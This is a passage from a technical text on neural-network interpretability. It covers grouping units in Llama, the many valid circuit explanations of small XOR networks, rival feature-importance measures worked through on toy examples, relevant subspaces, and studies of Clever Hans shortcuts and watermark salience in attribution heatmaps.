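The input profile shows which tokens activated the unit, and the output profile shows which next tokens it promoted or suppressed. Together they cover more than the text around a top example. After the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a unit's activation well.

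ADAG groups units whose input and output profiles are both similar. In the two-unit network, the input profiles are (2, −1) and (2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both units contribute positively to the only output, so their output similarity is 1. ADAG combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75. If the units had opposite effects on the output, the result would be zero, which keeps such units in separate groups. Language models then write one description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs, and score each description by how well it predicts the profile.

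On eight groups that people had selected for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, ADAG's automatic input descriptions scored 0.774 and an expert's scored 0.779. For output descriptions, ADAG's scored 0.812 and the expert's scored 0.648. The comparison is biased towards ADAG because it used the same score to pick the best of 20 descriptions.

Arora and colleagues then let ADAG form its own groups and switched them off one at a time. Normally, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group for the first token of a capital city, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

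A second test used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. ADAG formed 20 groups from about 150 variants of the prompt. The researchers switched groups off or doubled their activations, and a language model judged 50 answers in each condition. When no groups were changed, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| ADAG's label for the group | Correlation with harmful answers across variants | Harmful, group off | Harmful, group doubled |
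|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The top two groups behaved as their correlations suggest. The first has only 13 units and responds to the word "pills", and the second responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice. But some of the effect may come from damage to the model, since the share of incoherent answers rose from 5% to 21% when the first group was turned off.

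The effects of the other three groups contradicted their correlations. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although its correlation suggested they would become more common. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful answers. A plausible label and a correlation across prompts were therefore not enough to predict even the direction of a group's effect, which only the intervention revealed.

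### Many explanations of one small network

Interventions can rule out an explanation, but more than one may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could test almost every explanation. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

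The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they then listed the ways its units could be read as logical steps, such as AND or OR, and still fit the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for units that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter than matching activations, but 159 assignments of units to steps passed it perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

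As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

A single decision of the two-unit network shows how this can happen. Suppose the network chooses the class whenever f is above 1. At x = (2, 1), h₁ alone gives f = 2 and h₂ alone gives f = 3, so each is a circuit that reproduces the decision. Someone who found only h₁ might conclude that the network classifies this input by comparing x₁ with x₂, but showing that h₁ is enough to produce the decision does not show how the network produces it. The contributions of 2 and 3 have no such ambiguity once the baseline and the rule are fixed.

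Removing the circuit from the intact network would reveal the mistake here, because the other unit still produces the class. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, which also account for the parts left out of an explanation. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would solve the problem, because a rival explanation may need only one more unit. Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict what the network will do and how to change it. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer who wants to stop harmful answers, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses.

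It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. The researchers found 3,209 circuits in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only a final part of it, with three units per hidden layer. Studies of the Dallas question in different models, some using learned features and others using units, found the same two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. This agreement supports the general outline, but each study could have missed another mechanism that fits equally well.

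*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so each component's intended role was known in advance. Language-model agents proposed a role for each component and ran experiments to check it. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components, but no agent's detailed descriptions scored above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started from reasonable hypotheses and failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code did not run, or their experiments were inconclusive.

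## Ranking input dimensions for the whole task

Switching off units shows which of them a network depends on over a whole dataset. A similar approach can show which input dimensions, such as table columns or pixels, matter for the whole task. Several measures can rank inputs this way, but they give different rankings even for the two-microphone model. In that model, x₁ = y + e records the speaker and the fan, x₂ = e records only the fan, and the output is x₁ − x₂. As before, y has variance 1 and e has variance 4. Here we also assume that both are normally distributed.

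### Five measures

The simplest approach is to compute local attributions for many examples and average their absolute values. This shows how far each input typically moves the output. For this model, gradient times input gives the attributions x₁ and −x₂. The average absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the scores are 1.78 for x₁ and 1.60 for x₂. The calculation doesn't use the targets, so it cannot show whether an input makes the predictions better or worse.

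Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. One shuffles the values of x_j across the examples and records how much the error rises:

P_j = E[(y − f(x̃_j, x_rest))²] − E[(y − f(x))²]

Here x̃_j is the shuffled value and x_rest stands for the other inputs. The two-microphone model normally makes no error. Shuffling x₂ makes it subtract the fan noise from a different moment, so its error is the difference between two independent noise values, which has variance 4 + 4 = 8. Shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 1 + 5 + 4 = 10.

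Removal with refitting trains a new model f₋ⱼ without the input and compares the two errors:

R_j = E[(y − f₋ⱼ(x_rest))²] − E[(y − f(x))²]

This method shows what the input adds when all the others are available. The best model without x₁ has an error of 1, and the best model without x₂ has an error of 0.8, so the scores are 1.0 and 0.8. Statisticians also call the method LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

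A fourth measure, dependence on the target, is how much of the target's variance x_j alone can explain. It does not depend on the other inputs or the trained model. It is 0.2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, considers every combination of inputs. It defines the predictive power of a subset S as the reduction in error compared with always predicting the average:

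v(S) = E[(y − E[f(x)])²] − E[(y − f_S(x_S))²]

The restricted model f_S(x_S) is the average of f(x) over all cases with the same values of the inputs in S. SAGE then divides the total among the inputs with the Shapley formula. For the two microphones, v is 0.2 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 1 for both. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.4. x₁ adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.6.

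The table also covers the two identical thermometers. Both show the target exactly, with variance 1, and the model reads only one of them.

| Measure | Microphone x₁ | Microphone x₂ | Thermometer the model reads | Unused thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of attributions | 1.78 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal with refitting | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
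| Dependence on the target | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SAGE | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dependence on the target is the only measure that gives x₂ a score of zero, because it is computed for x₂ without x₁. All the others include the benefit or effect of subtracting x₂ from x₁. Refitting has the opposite problem with the thermometers. It gives both a score of zero because either can replace the other, although a model without any thermometer would fail completely.

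Two recent proposals for what a measure must do contradict each other on this example. The statistical association property of Haufe and colleagues requires a score of zero for x₂, because x₂ is independent of the target. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a "minimal axiom" that an input should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide. This axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂, because x₂ adds information to x₁. Anyone choosing a measure therefore has to decide which kind of importance they want.

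### How correlated inputs distort permutation

Always predicting the average of y would give a squared error of 1, yet shuffling x₁ raises the error by 10, so the score can't measure how much information x₁ provides. Most of the score comes from pairs of x₁ and x₂ values that never occur together in the real data. Shuffling raises the variance of x₁ − x₂ from 1 to 9.

A linear model follows the same formula everywhere, but a neural network's output for such pairs can be almost anything. Reyero Lobo and colleagues credit this objection to Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, who argued in 2021 that permutation forces a model to extrapolate.

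Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical, both are independent of y, and the model computes x₁ − x₂, which is 0 for every real input. If x₁, x₂ and y each have variance 1, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 3. So x₁ gets an importance of 2, even though it contains no information about y and never affects a real prediction.

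Conditional permutation avoids impossible pairs by drawing the new value of x_j only from cases where the other inputs are the same. Exact matches are rare, so one can instead predict x_j from the other inputs and shuffle only the prediction errors. For x₂, the best prediction is 0.8x₁, so the new value is 0.8x₁ plus the prediction error from another example. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that this procedure assumes the errors have the same spread whatever the values of the other inputs.

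In Ewald and colleagues' example, the conditional score of x₁ is 0, as it should be. For the microphones, the scores fall from (10, 8) to (2.0, 1.6), which is twice the refitting scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional scores are always twice the refitting scores for squared error when the model is the best possible one. A refitted model predicts the average outcome given the remaining inputs. The original model with a redrawn input effectively predicts one random outcome from the same distribution, so the spread of these outcomes is added to the error a second time.

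Conditional permutation is therefore another way to estimate what refitting measures, and it also gives both thermometers a score of zero. It doesn't need a new prediction model for each input, but it needs a model of how each input depends on the rest. The score of an input that adds nothing still tends to zero as long as either the model for the target or the model for the input is correct.

Researchers disagree about what ordinary permutation importance measures. Ewald and colleagues relate it to whether an input on its own is associated with the target, and consider it unsuitable for finding out whether the input adds anything to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue the reverse, because a well-trained model's output doesn't depend on inputs that add nothing to the others, so shuffling them has no effect. The second microphone supports their view, since it has a score of 8 but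 no association with the target on its own.

Their experiments support it too. In simulated data with ten correlated inputs, permutation importance was close to zero for an input that the target did not depend on, whereas its SAGE value was not. In data on bicycle rentals, permutation importance was zero for the year. That is unsurprising if the other inputs include the number of days since the start of the data, which determines the year and which Ewald and colleagues list among their inputs. But the argument requires a model close to the best possible one, so Ewald and colleagues' warning still applies to a poorly fitted network.

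### SAGE in practice

SAGE also credits inputs that the target doesn't depend on. If y equals x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with it, x₂ can explain 36% of the variance when it is added first and none when it is added after x₁. Its score is the average, 0.18, although the best model never uses it. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and say it may sometimes be desirable.

Calculating the restricted models exactly requires conditional sampling, which is difficult, so Covert and colleagues' program uses marginal sampling instead. This changes the result for the microphones from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0). With x₁ alone, the program replaces x₂ with its average of zero. The model then outputs x₁, with an error of 4, so v is 1 − 4 = −3. With x₂ alone, the error is 5 and v is −4. x₂ therefore contributes −4 if added first and 1 − (−3) = 4 if added second, which averages to 0.

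This zero does not mean that one can remove x₂. It also contradicts Reyero Lobo and colleagues' result that marginal SAGE gives zero only to inputs that add nothing to the others. Anyone who reports SAGE values should state which kind of sampling produced them.

Covert and colleagues tested whether adding up the scores of a group of inputs gives a good estimate of how useful the group is. For each of five datasets, they trained new models on several thousand subsets of the inputs and compared the models' performance with the subsets' total scores.

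| Measure | Bank marketing | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Each input alone | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Removal with refitting | 0.978 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

The numbers are correlations, so higher is better. SAGE was best or nearly best everywhere, but its lead over permutation importance never exceeded 0.003. Refitting failed on the genes and digits because removing one gene or pixel makes almost no difference when many others contain similar information, so the measured differences are mostly random variation between training runs.

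SAGE has a clearer advantage in monitoring, which requires the targets as well as the outputs. Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in new data for the bank model. The month's SAGE value fell well below its value in the original data, which revealed the corrupted column.

### Testing a named property

These measures need an input that one can shuffle or remove. The symmetry of a skin lesion is not an input dimension but a property of the whole picture, and changing it would also change the lesion's area, border and colours. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proposed a test that changes nothing. One measures the property X in many pictures, records the network's output P for each and checks whether the two are statistically dependent among pictures with the same true label:

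X and P are dependent, given the label

A property can vary with the output merely because both vary with the label, so it is important to compare pictures that have the same label. In one experiment, a network with a single filter of 3 × 2 pixels distinguished boxes from crosses. Seven patterns of this size occurred only in boxes, and each explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output, although the filter could match only one of them. Once the researchers controlled for the label, only the pattern that matched the filter was still significantly related to the output.

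The argument relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are dependent, one causes the other or a third causes both. The output cannot cause the property, so if the label is the only possible common cause, any dependence that remains after controlling for the label must mean that the property influences the output.

Reimers and colleagues used the test to check whether an award-winning classifier of skin lesions relies on symmetry, as dermatologists do in diagnosis. The output for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, depended on symmetry (p = 0.022), but they found no dependence for melanoma (p = 0.632). The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if none exists. With two tests, 0.022 is only just below the stricter threshold of 0.025 that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The melanoma result does not prove that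 the network ignores symmetry, since the test may have missed a weak relation.

The test's main weakness is its assumption about common causes. For example, a model that computes 0.2x₁ doesn't use the second microphone's signal, x₂. But among cases with the same y, both the model's output and x₂ vary with the fan noise. The test doesn't control for this common cause, so it would count x₂ as relevant. Similarly, if larger lesions are less symmetric even within a class, a network that uses only size will appear to use symmetry.

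The test can also miss inputs that a model uses. The model x₁ − x₂ always outputs y, so its output does not vary among cases with the same y, and the test would count neither input as relevant. A significant result is best treated as a reason to investigate a property using pictures that differ in little besides that property.

### Relevant directions inside the network

Neither PatternLocal nor a ranking of pixels is of much use for ordinary photographs, because a pixel's position has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next. Directions in a hidden layer keep their meaning better, so one can ask how many of them matter for the task, and which.

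Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, estimated how many directions contain the information about the labels. Their method starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. For n examples, this gives an n × n table of similarities. Kernel principal component analysis breaks the table down into n components, ordered by how much of the variation in the data they account for. Each component u_i assigns one number to every example, and its match with the labels y is

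s_i = u_iᵀy

If the kernel suits the task, the leading components have large values of s_i and the rest contain only noise. The method looks for the dividing point d that best separates the two groups, by minimising

(d/n) log σ₁² + ((n − d)/n) log σ₂²

Here σ₁² is the average of s_i² over the first d components, and σ₂² is the average over the others. Suppose six components have s_i² values of 9, 4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the expression is 0.26 for d = 1, −0.91 for d = 2 and −0.41 for d = 3, and keeps rising after that. It is lowest at d = 2, so the estimate is two relevant dimensions. To study a layer of a network, one computes the similarities from the layer's activations.

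The result is a count of leading components, some of which may be unimportant. In the two-microphone data, the first ordinary principal component is the shared fan noise, which explains only 7% of the variance in y. The second component varies much less but explains the remaining 93%.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look instead for the directions that the trained network uses. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) needs two vectors for each example. One is the vector of activations a. The other, c, divides each unit's relevance by its activation, which shows how strongly the output responds to that unit. The relevance of a direction u with length 1 is then

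R = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

A direction scores highly if the activations are large along it and the output responds to it. PRCA finds the d orthogonal directions with the highest total relevance, averaged over examples of a class. Standard software can compute these directions as the leading eigenvectors of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

In the two-unit network at x = (2, 1), the activations are (1, 3) and the relevances are 2 and 3, so c = (2, 1). For this single example, the best direction is (0.66, 0.76), halfway between the directions of a and c. Its relevance is 6.04, more than the whole output of 5. The direction at right angles to it has relevance −1.04, so using only the best direction leaves out evidence against the class.

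For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chormai and colleagues collected 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training pictures. They kept one direction per class, computed heatmaps from its relevance, and removed patches from new pictures in the order the heatmaps gave. They did the same for seven scene classes. The table shows the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better.

| What the heatmap is based on | VGG-16, objects | NFNet-F0, objects | ResNet-18, scenes |
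|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant unit | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First ordinary principal component | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA beat the other single directions in all six tested combinations of network and attribution method, though its lead on the scenes was well within the margin of error. One direction can retain a surprising amount of the explanation. The researchers suggest that it can even improve on the whole layer by removing evidence against the class, but in the table it clearly outperformed the whole layer only for the VGG-16.

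One direction may still mix several concepts. The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several groups of directions, called subspaces. It rewards a subspace for being highly relevant to some pictures and hardly relevant to others, and it rewards the whole set for sharing relevance evenly between subspaces. It does this with generalised means:

M_p(t) = (average of tᵖ)^(1/p)

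DRSA uses p = 2 across pictures, which favours uneven values (4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2). It uses p = 0.5 across subspaces, which favours even values (4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2). There is no direct solution, so the program starts with random directions, improves them in small steps and restores the right angles between them after each step.

For a photograph of a basketball game, four subspaces separated the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. In a patch test that used all four heatmaps together, DRSA scored 2.81 on VGG-16 (lower is better), groups of units from Network Dissection scored 3.36, and random subspaces scored 4.07. A simpler version of DRSA that ignored how the output responds scored 3.20, but it did as well as DRSA on NFNet-F0.

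The subspaces can also show what classes have in common. Chormai and colleagues extracted eight subspaces from pictures of six kinds of butterfly. One responded to white dots and was relevant to both monarchs and admirals, and another responded to an orange and black texture found only on monarchs. These subspaces describe the whole task without assuming that a pixel has a fixed meaning. But both methods depend on attributions, so a direction that only helps to cancel noise can still count as relevant.

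### Choosing a measure

Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose explanation methods mainly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their expectations. The choice of method can change the conclusion. When Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals, permutation and refitting both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the six most important inputs, but ranked them differently.

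Permutation importance is the most useful starting point for auditing a model. It distinguishes a column the model uses from an unused copy, which refitting, conditional permutation and SAGE with conditional sampling cannot do. When inputs are correlated, the auditor should not take the size of the score literally. Since a protected attribute can be a suppressor, as in Haufe and colleagues' hiring example, the auditor should also check whether the model's outputs vary with that attribute across real applicants.

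Someone deciding which data to collect needs to know what a measurement adds to the others, which calls for refitting or conditional permutation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that refitting gave more variable scores than conditional permutation. With either method, one should drop inputs one at a time and recalculate the scores after each, because two duplicates both score zero and dropping both would lose their information. A doctor may want to know whether a few cheap blood tests can replace an expensive one. For this purpose, Ewald and colleagues describe relative feature importance, a version of permutation that preserves the input's relation only to a chosen set of other inputs.

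Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can show both whether an input is associated with the target and whether it adds information to the other inputs, so scientific inference usually needs two measures. Reporting an input's dependence on the target alongside its refitting score covers both. The second microphone scores 0 on dependence and 0.8 on refitting, so a scientist should not treat it as a trace of the speaker. The same pattern can come from an interaction, as in XOR with two random inputs, where neither input is informative without the other.

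A ranking does not protect against false discoveries, so scientists should test whether a score differs from zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that an ordinary t-test on permutation importance produces too many false positives when inputs are strongly correlated, and that they know of no fully valid test for it. Valid tests exist for refitting and conditional permutation, and software such as the R package *xplainfi* (2026) combines importance measures with statistical inference. Even a significant score does not show that changing the input would change the target. For example, turning down the first microphone lowers x₁ but does not make the speaker quieter.

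## Testing whether attributions reveal reliance on a watermark

A ranking of inputs can show that a model depends on a suspicious column in a table. An object in a photograph, such as a watermark, has no column, so people use heatmaps to check whether the model relies on it. Researchers call getting the right answer for the wrong reason the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. According to Samek and Müller, Hans was right in about 90% of cases because he could read the answer from the questioner's reactions.

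### The copyright tag on the horse pictures

The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was an older kind of classifier, in which a linear model predicts the class from Fisher vectors that summarise the small-scale patterns in the whole picture and in seven parts of it.

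The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, but relevance propagation gave very different heatmaps for them. On one photograph, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Samek and Müller explain that the pictures were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a watermark. The competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

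Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it predicted "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output or its heatmap. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had suggested that it relied on the tag, but the edits showed that the tag affected its prediction.

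The researchers think the Fisher vector classifier's design contributed to its reliance on the watermark. Its linear model has separate input dimensions for each part of the image, so it can give large weights to one corner. The neural network had also learned about similar animals from a much larger collection of images.

### Clustering heatmaps into strategies

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

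1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrink it, for example to 20 × 20 values.
2. Connect two heatmaps, w_ij = 1, if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Otherwise w_ij = 0.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W contains the connections and the diagonal matrix D contains the number of connections each heatmap has.
4. Look for a sudden jump between consecutive eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

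Suppose four heatmaps are connected only in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. If a weak connection of 0.1 joins the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The jump after the second eigenvalue remains, so the method tolerates some overlap between groups.

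SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps: relying on the horse and rider, on hurdles and similar surroundings, on the copyright tag in portrait pictures, and on the copyright tag in landscape pictures.

The same analysis found only one main group when applied to the photographs themselves, so the four groups did not simply reflect how the photographs looked. It also found only one main group in the neural network's heatmaps.

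SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

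A person still has to judge which strategies are legitimate. The method also depends on differences between heatmaps, so a shortcut that appears in every picture of a class would not form a separate group.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model that learned from pictures without class labels, so a shortcut in that model can affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts. The preprint, later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), describes its finding as the first of its kind, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the effect in every anomaly detector it studied.

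A model without classes has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why it represents two pictures as similar. If the model turns pictures x and x′ into lists of features Φ(x) and Φ(x′), their similarity is the sum of the products Φ_k(x)Φ_k(x′). A method called BiLRP divides each feature's value among the pixels of its picture and multiplies the results:

R_ij = Σ_k R_i(Φ_k(x)) R_j(Φ_k(x′))

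Suppose the model has one feature. Its value in the first X-ray is 4, with 3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs. Its value in the second is 2, all from text. The similarity is the product of the two values, 8. Of this, 6 comes from pairing the text in both X-rays (3 × 2), and 2 comes from pairing the lungs in the first with the text in the second (1 × 2).

The table shows what the explanations highlighted and how performance changed when the researchers altered or selected the test pictures. Performance is measured by accuracy in the first four rows and by F1-score in the last.

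| Model and task | Highlighted | Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 in X-rays | text in the picture | only pictures from the smaller of two sources | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP, kinds of truck | text in a logo | the logo added to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, kinds of fish | people | only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, kinds of fish | people | only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
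| D2Neighbors, factory defects | fine detail, including background | smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 |

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical pictures and captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise altered copies of the same picture. D2Neighbors looks for defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of faultless ones. When the resizing method changed, the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the new pictures were better quality.

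The X-ray result is the weakest evidence of reliance on text. The test contained only 25 COVID-negative pictures from the smaller source, and the classifier wrongly labelled ten of them (40%) as positive. The two sources may also differ in ways other than text. The fish results need similar caution, because a network trained with labels also lost 2.0 percentage points on the pictures with people.

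The truck experiment is more convincing because it changed only the logo. CLIP lost 4.5 points, while SimCLR lost 0.3 and Barlow Twins lost nothing. This matches the explanations, in which only CLIP used the logo and the other two used the truck. The researchers then removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Its accuracy rose to 85.0% on pictures with the logo and did not fall on ordinary pictures. Similarly, blurring the input raised the defect detector's score to 0.93 after the change in resizing.

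### Cats, dogs and a controlled watermark

In these studies, the highlighted features were usually both conspicuous and useful to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the model relies on it or simply because it stands out. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs, and created three versions of the data with a bright, translucent watermark:

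- *Informative:* 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark.
- *Uninformative:* 50% of each had it.
- *Absent:* no picture had it.

For each version, they trained small convolutional networks with different random starting weights on five splits of the data. The table shows the networks' AUC on all three kinds of test data. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

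| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The networks in the middle row did equally well on all three tests.

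Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They ignored the signs of the attributions and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = (average attribution per watermark pixel) / (average attribution per pixel in the whole picture)

A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice as much attribution as the average pixel. The table shows the averages for cat pictures with the watermark.

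| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector, no network | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

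Deconvolution is similar to guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients, and the alpha-beta rule weights positive and negative contributions differently. Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24 with all five methods.

All methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the networks had learned to use it as a shortcut. The values were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark during training. Someone who saw only one of those networks' heatmaps could easily conclude that the network had learned a shortcut that did not exist in its training data.

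Across all pictures and networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Including networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but mostly because the watermark received *more* importance in those networks.

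The 3% understates the effect of training because it is a share of a total that includes the large difference between pictures with and without the watermark. With the alpha-beta rule, adding the watermark to a cat picture raised RIW by 1.10 when the watermark had been informative in training and by 0.79 when it had not. This difference is sizeable, but someone with only one network has nothing to compare its heatmap with.

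### Brightness and the choice of baseline

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. This does not change what the picture shows, and the newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of the area it covered, even for networks that relied on it. Integrated gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark.

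A linear model shows how this can happen. Let f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ = 0.9 is a bright pixel and x₂ = 0.3 is a dark one. Gradient times input gives attributions of 0.45 and 0.15. Inverting the pixel values changes them to 0.1 and 0.7, and the same function of the picture becomes 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The attributions are now −0.05 and −0.35. In absolute value, the bright pixel's attribution is three times the dark pixel's before inversion and a seventh of it after.

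The implicit baseline is zero in both cases, so inverting the values changes it from a black picture to a white one. Part of the preference for bright regions is therefore a known consequence of the baseline, and a different baseline might reduce that preference. The baseline cannot explain all the results, because two methods highlighted the watermark under both encodings.

A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. To make lightness informative in one version of the data, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version reached an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. The researchers then measured the share of the attribution that went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. With four of the five methods, this share was higher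 for brighter pictures and lower for darker ones, regardless of what the networks had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as one would want, giving lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures only when lightness had been informative in training.

### How far the result goes

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on low-level properties of the test image, largely regardless of the model. Their data clearly support the narrower conclusion that a highlighted watermark does not show that the model learned a shortcut, but we have several reasons to doubt the broader conclusion.

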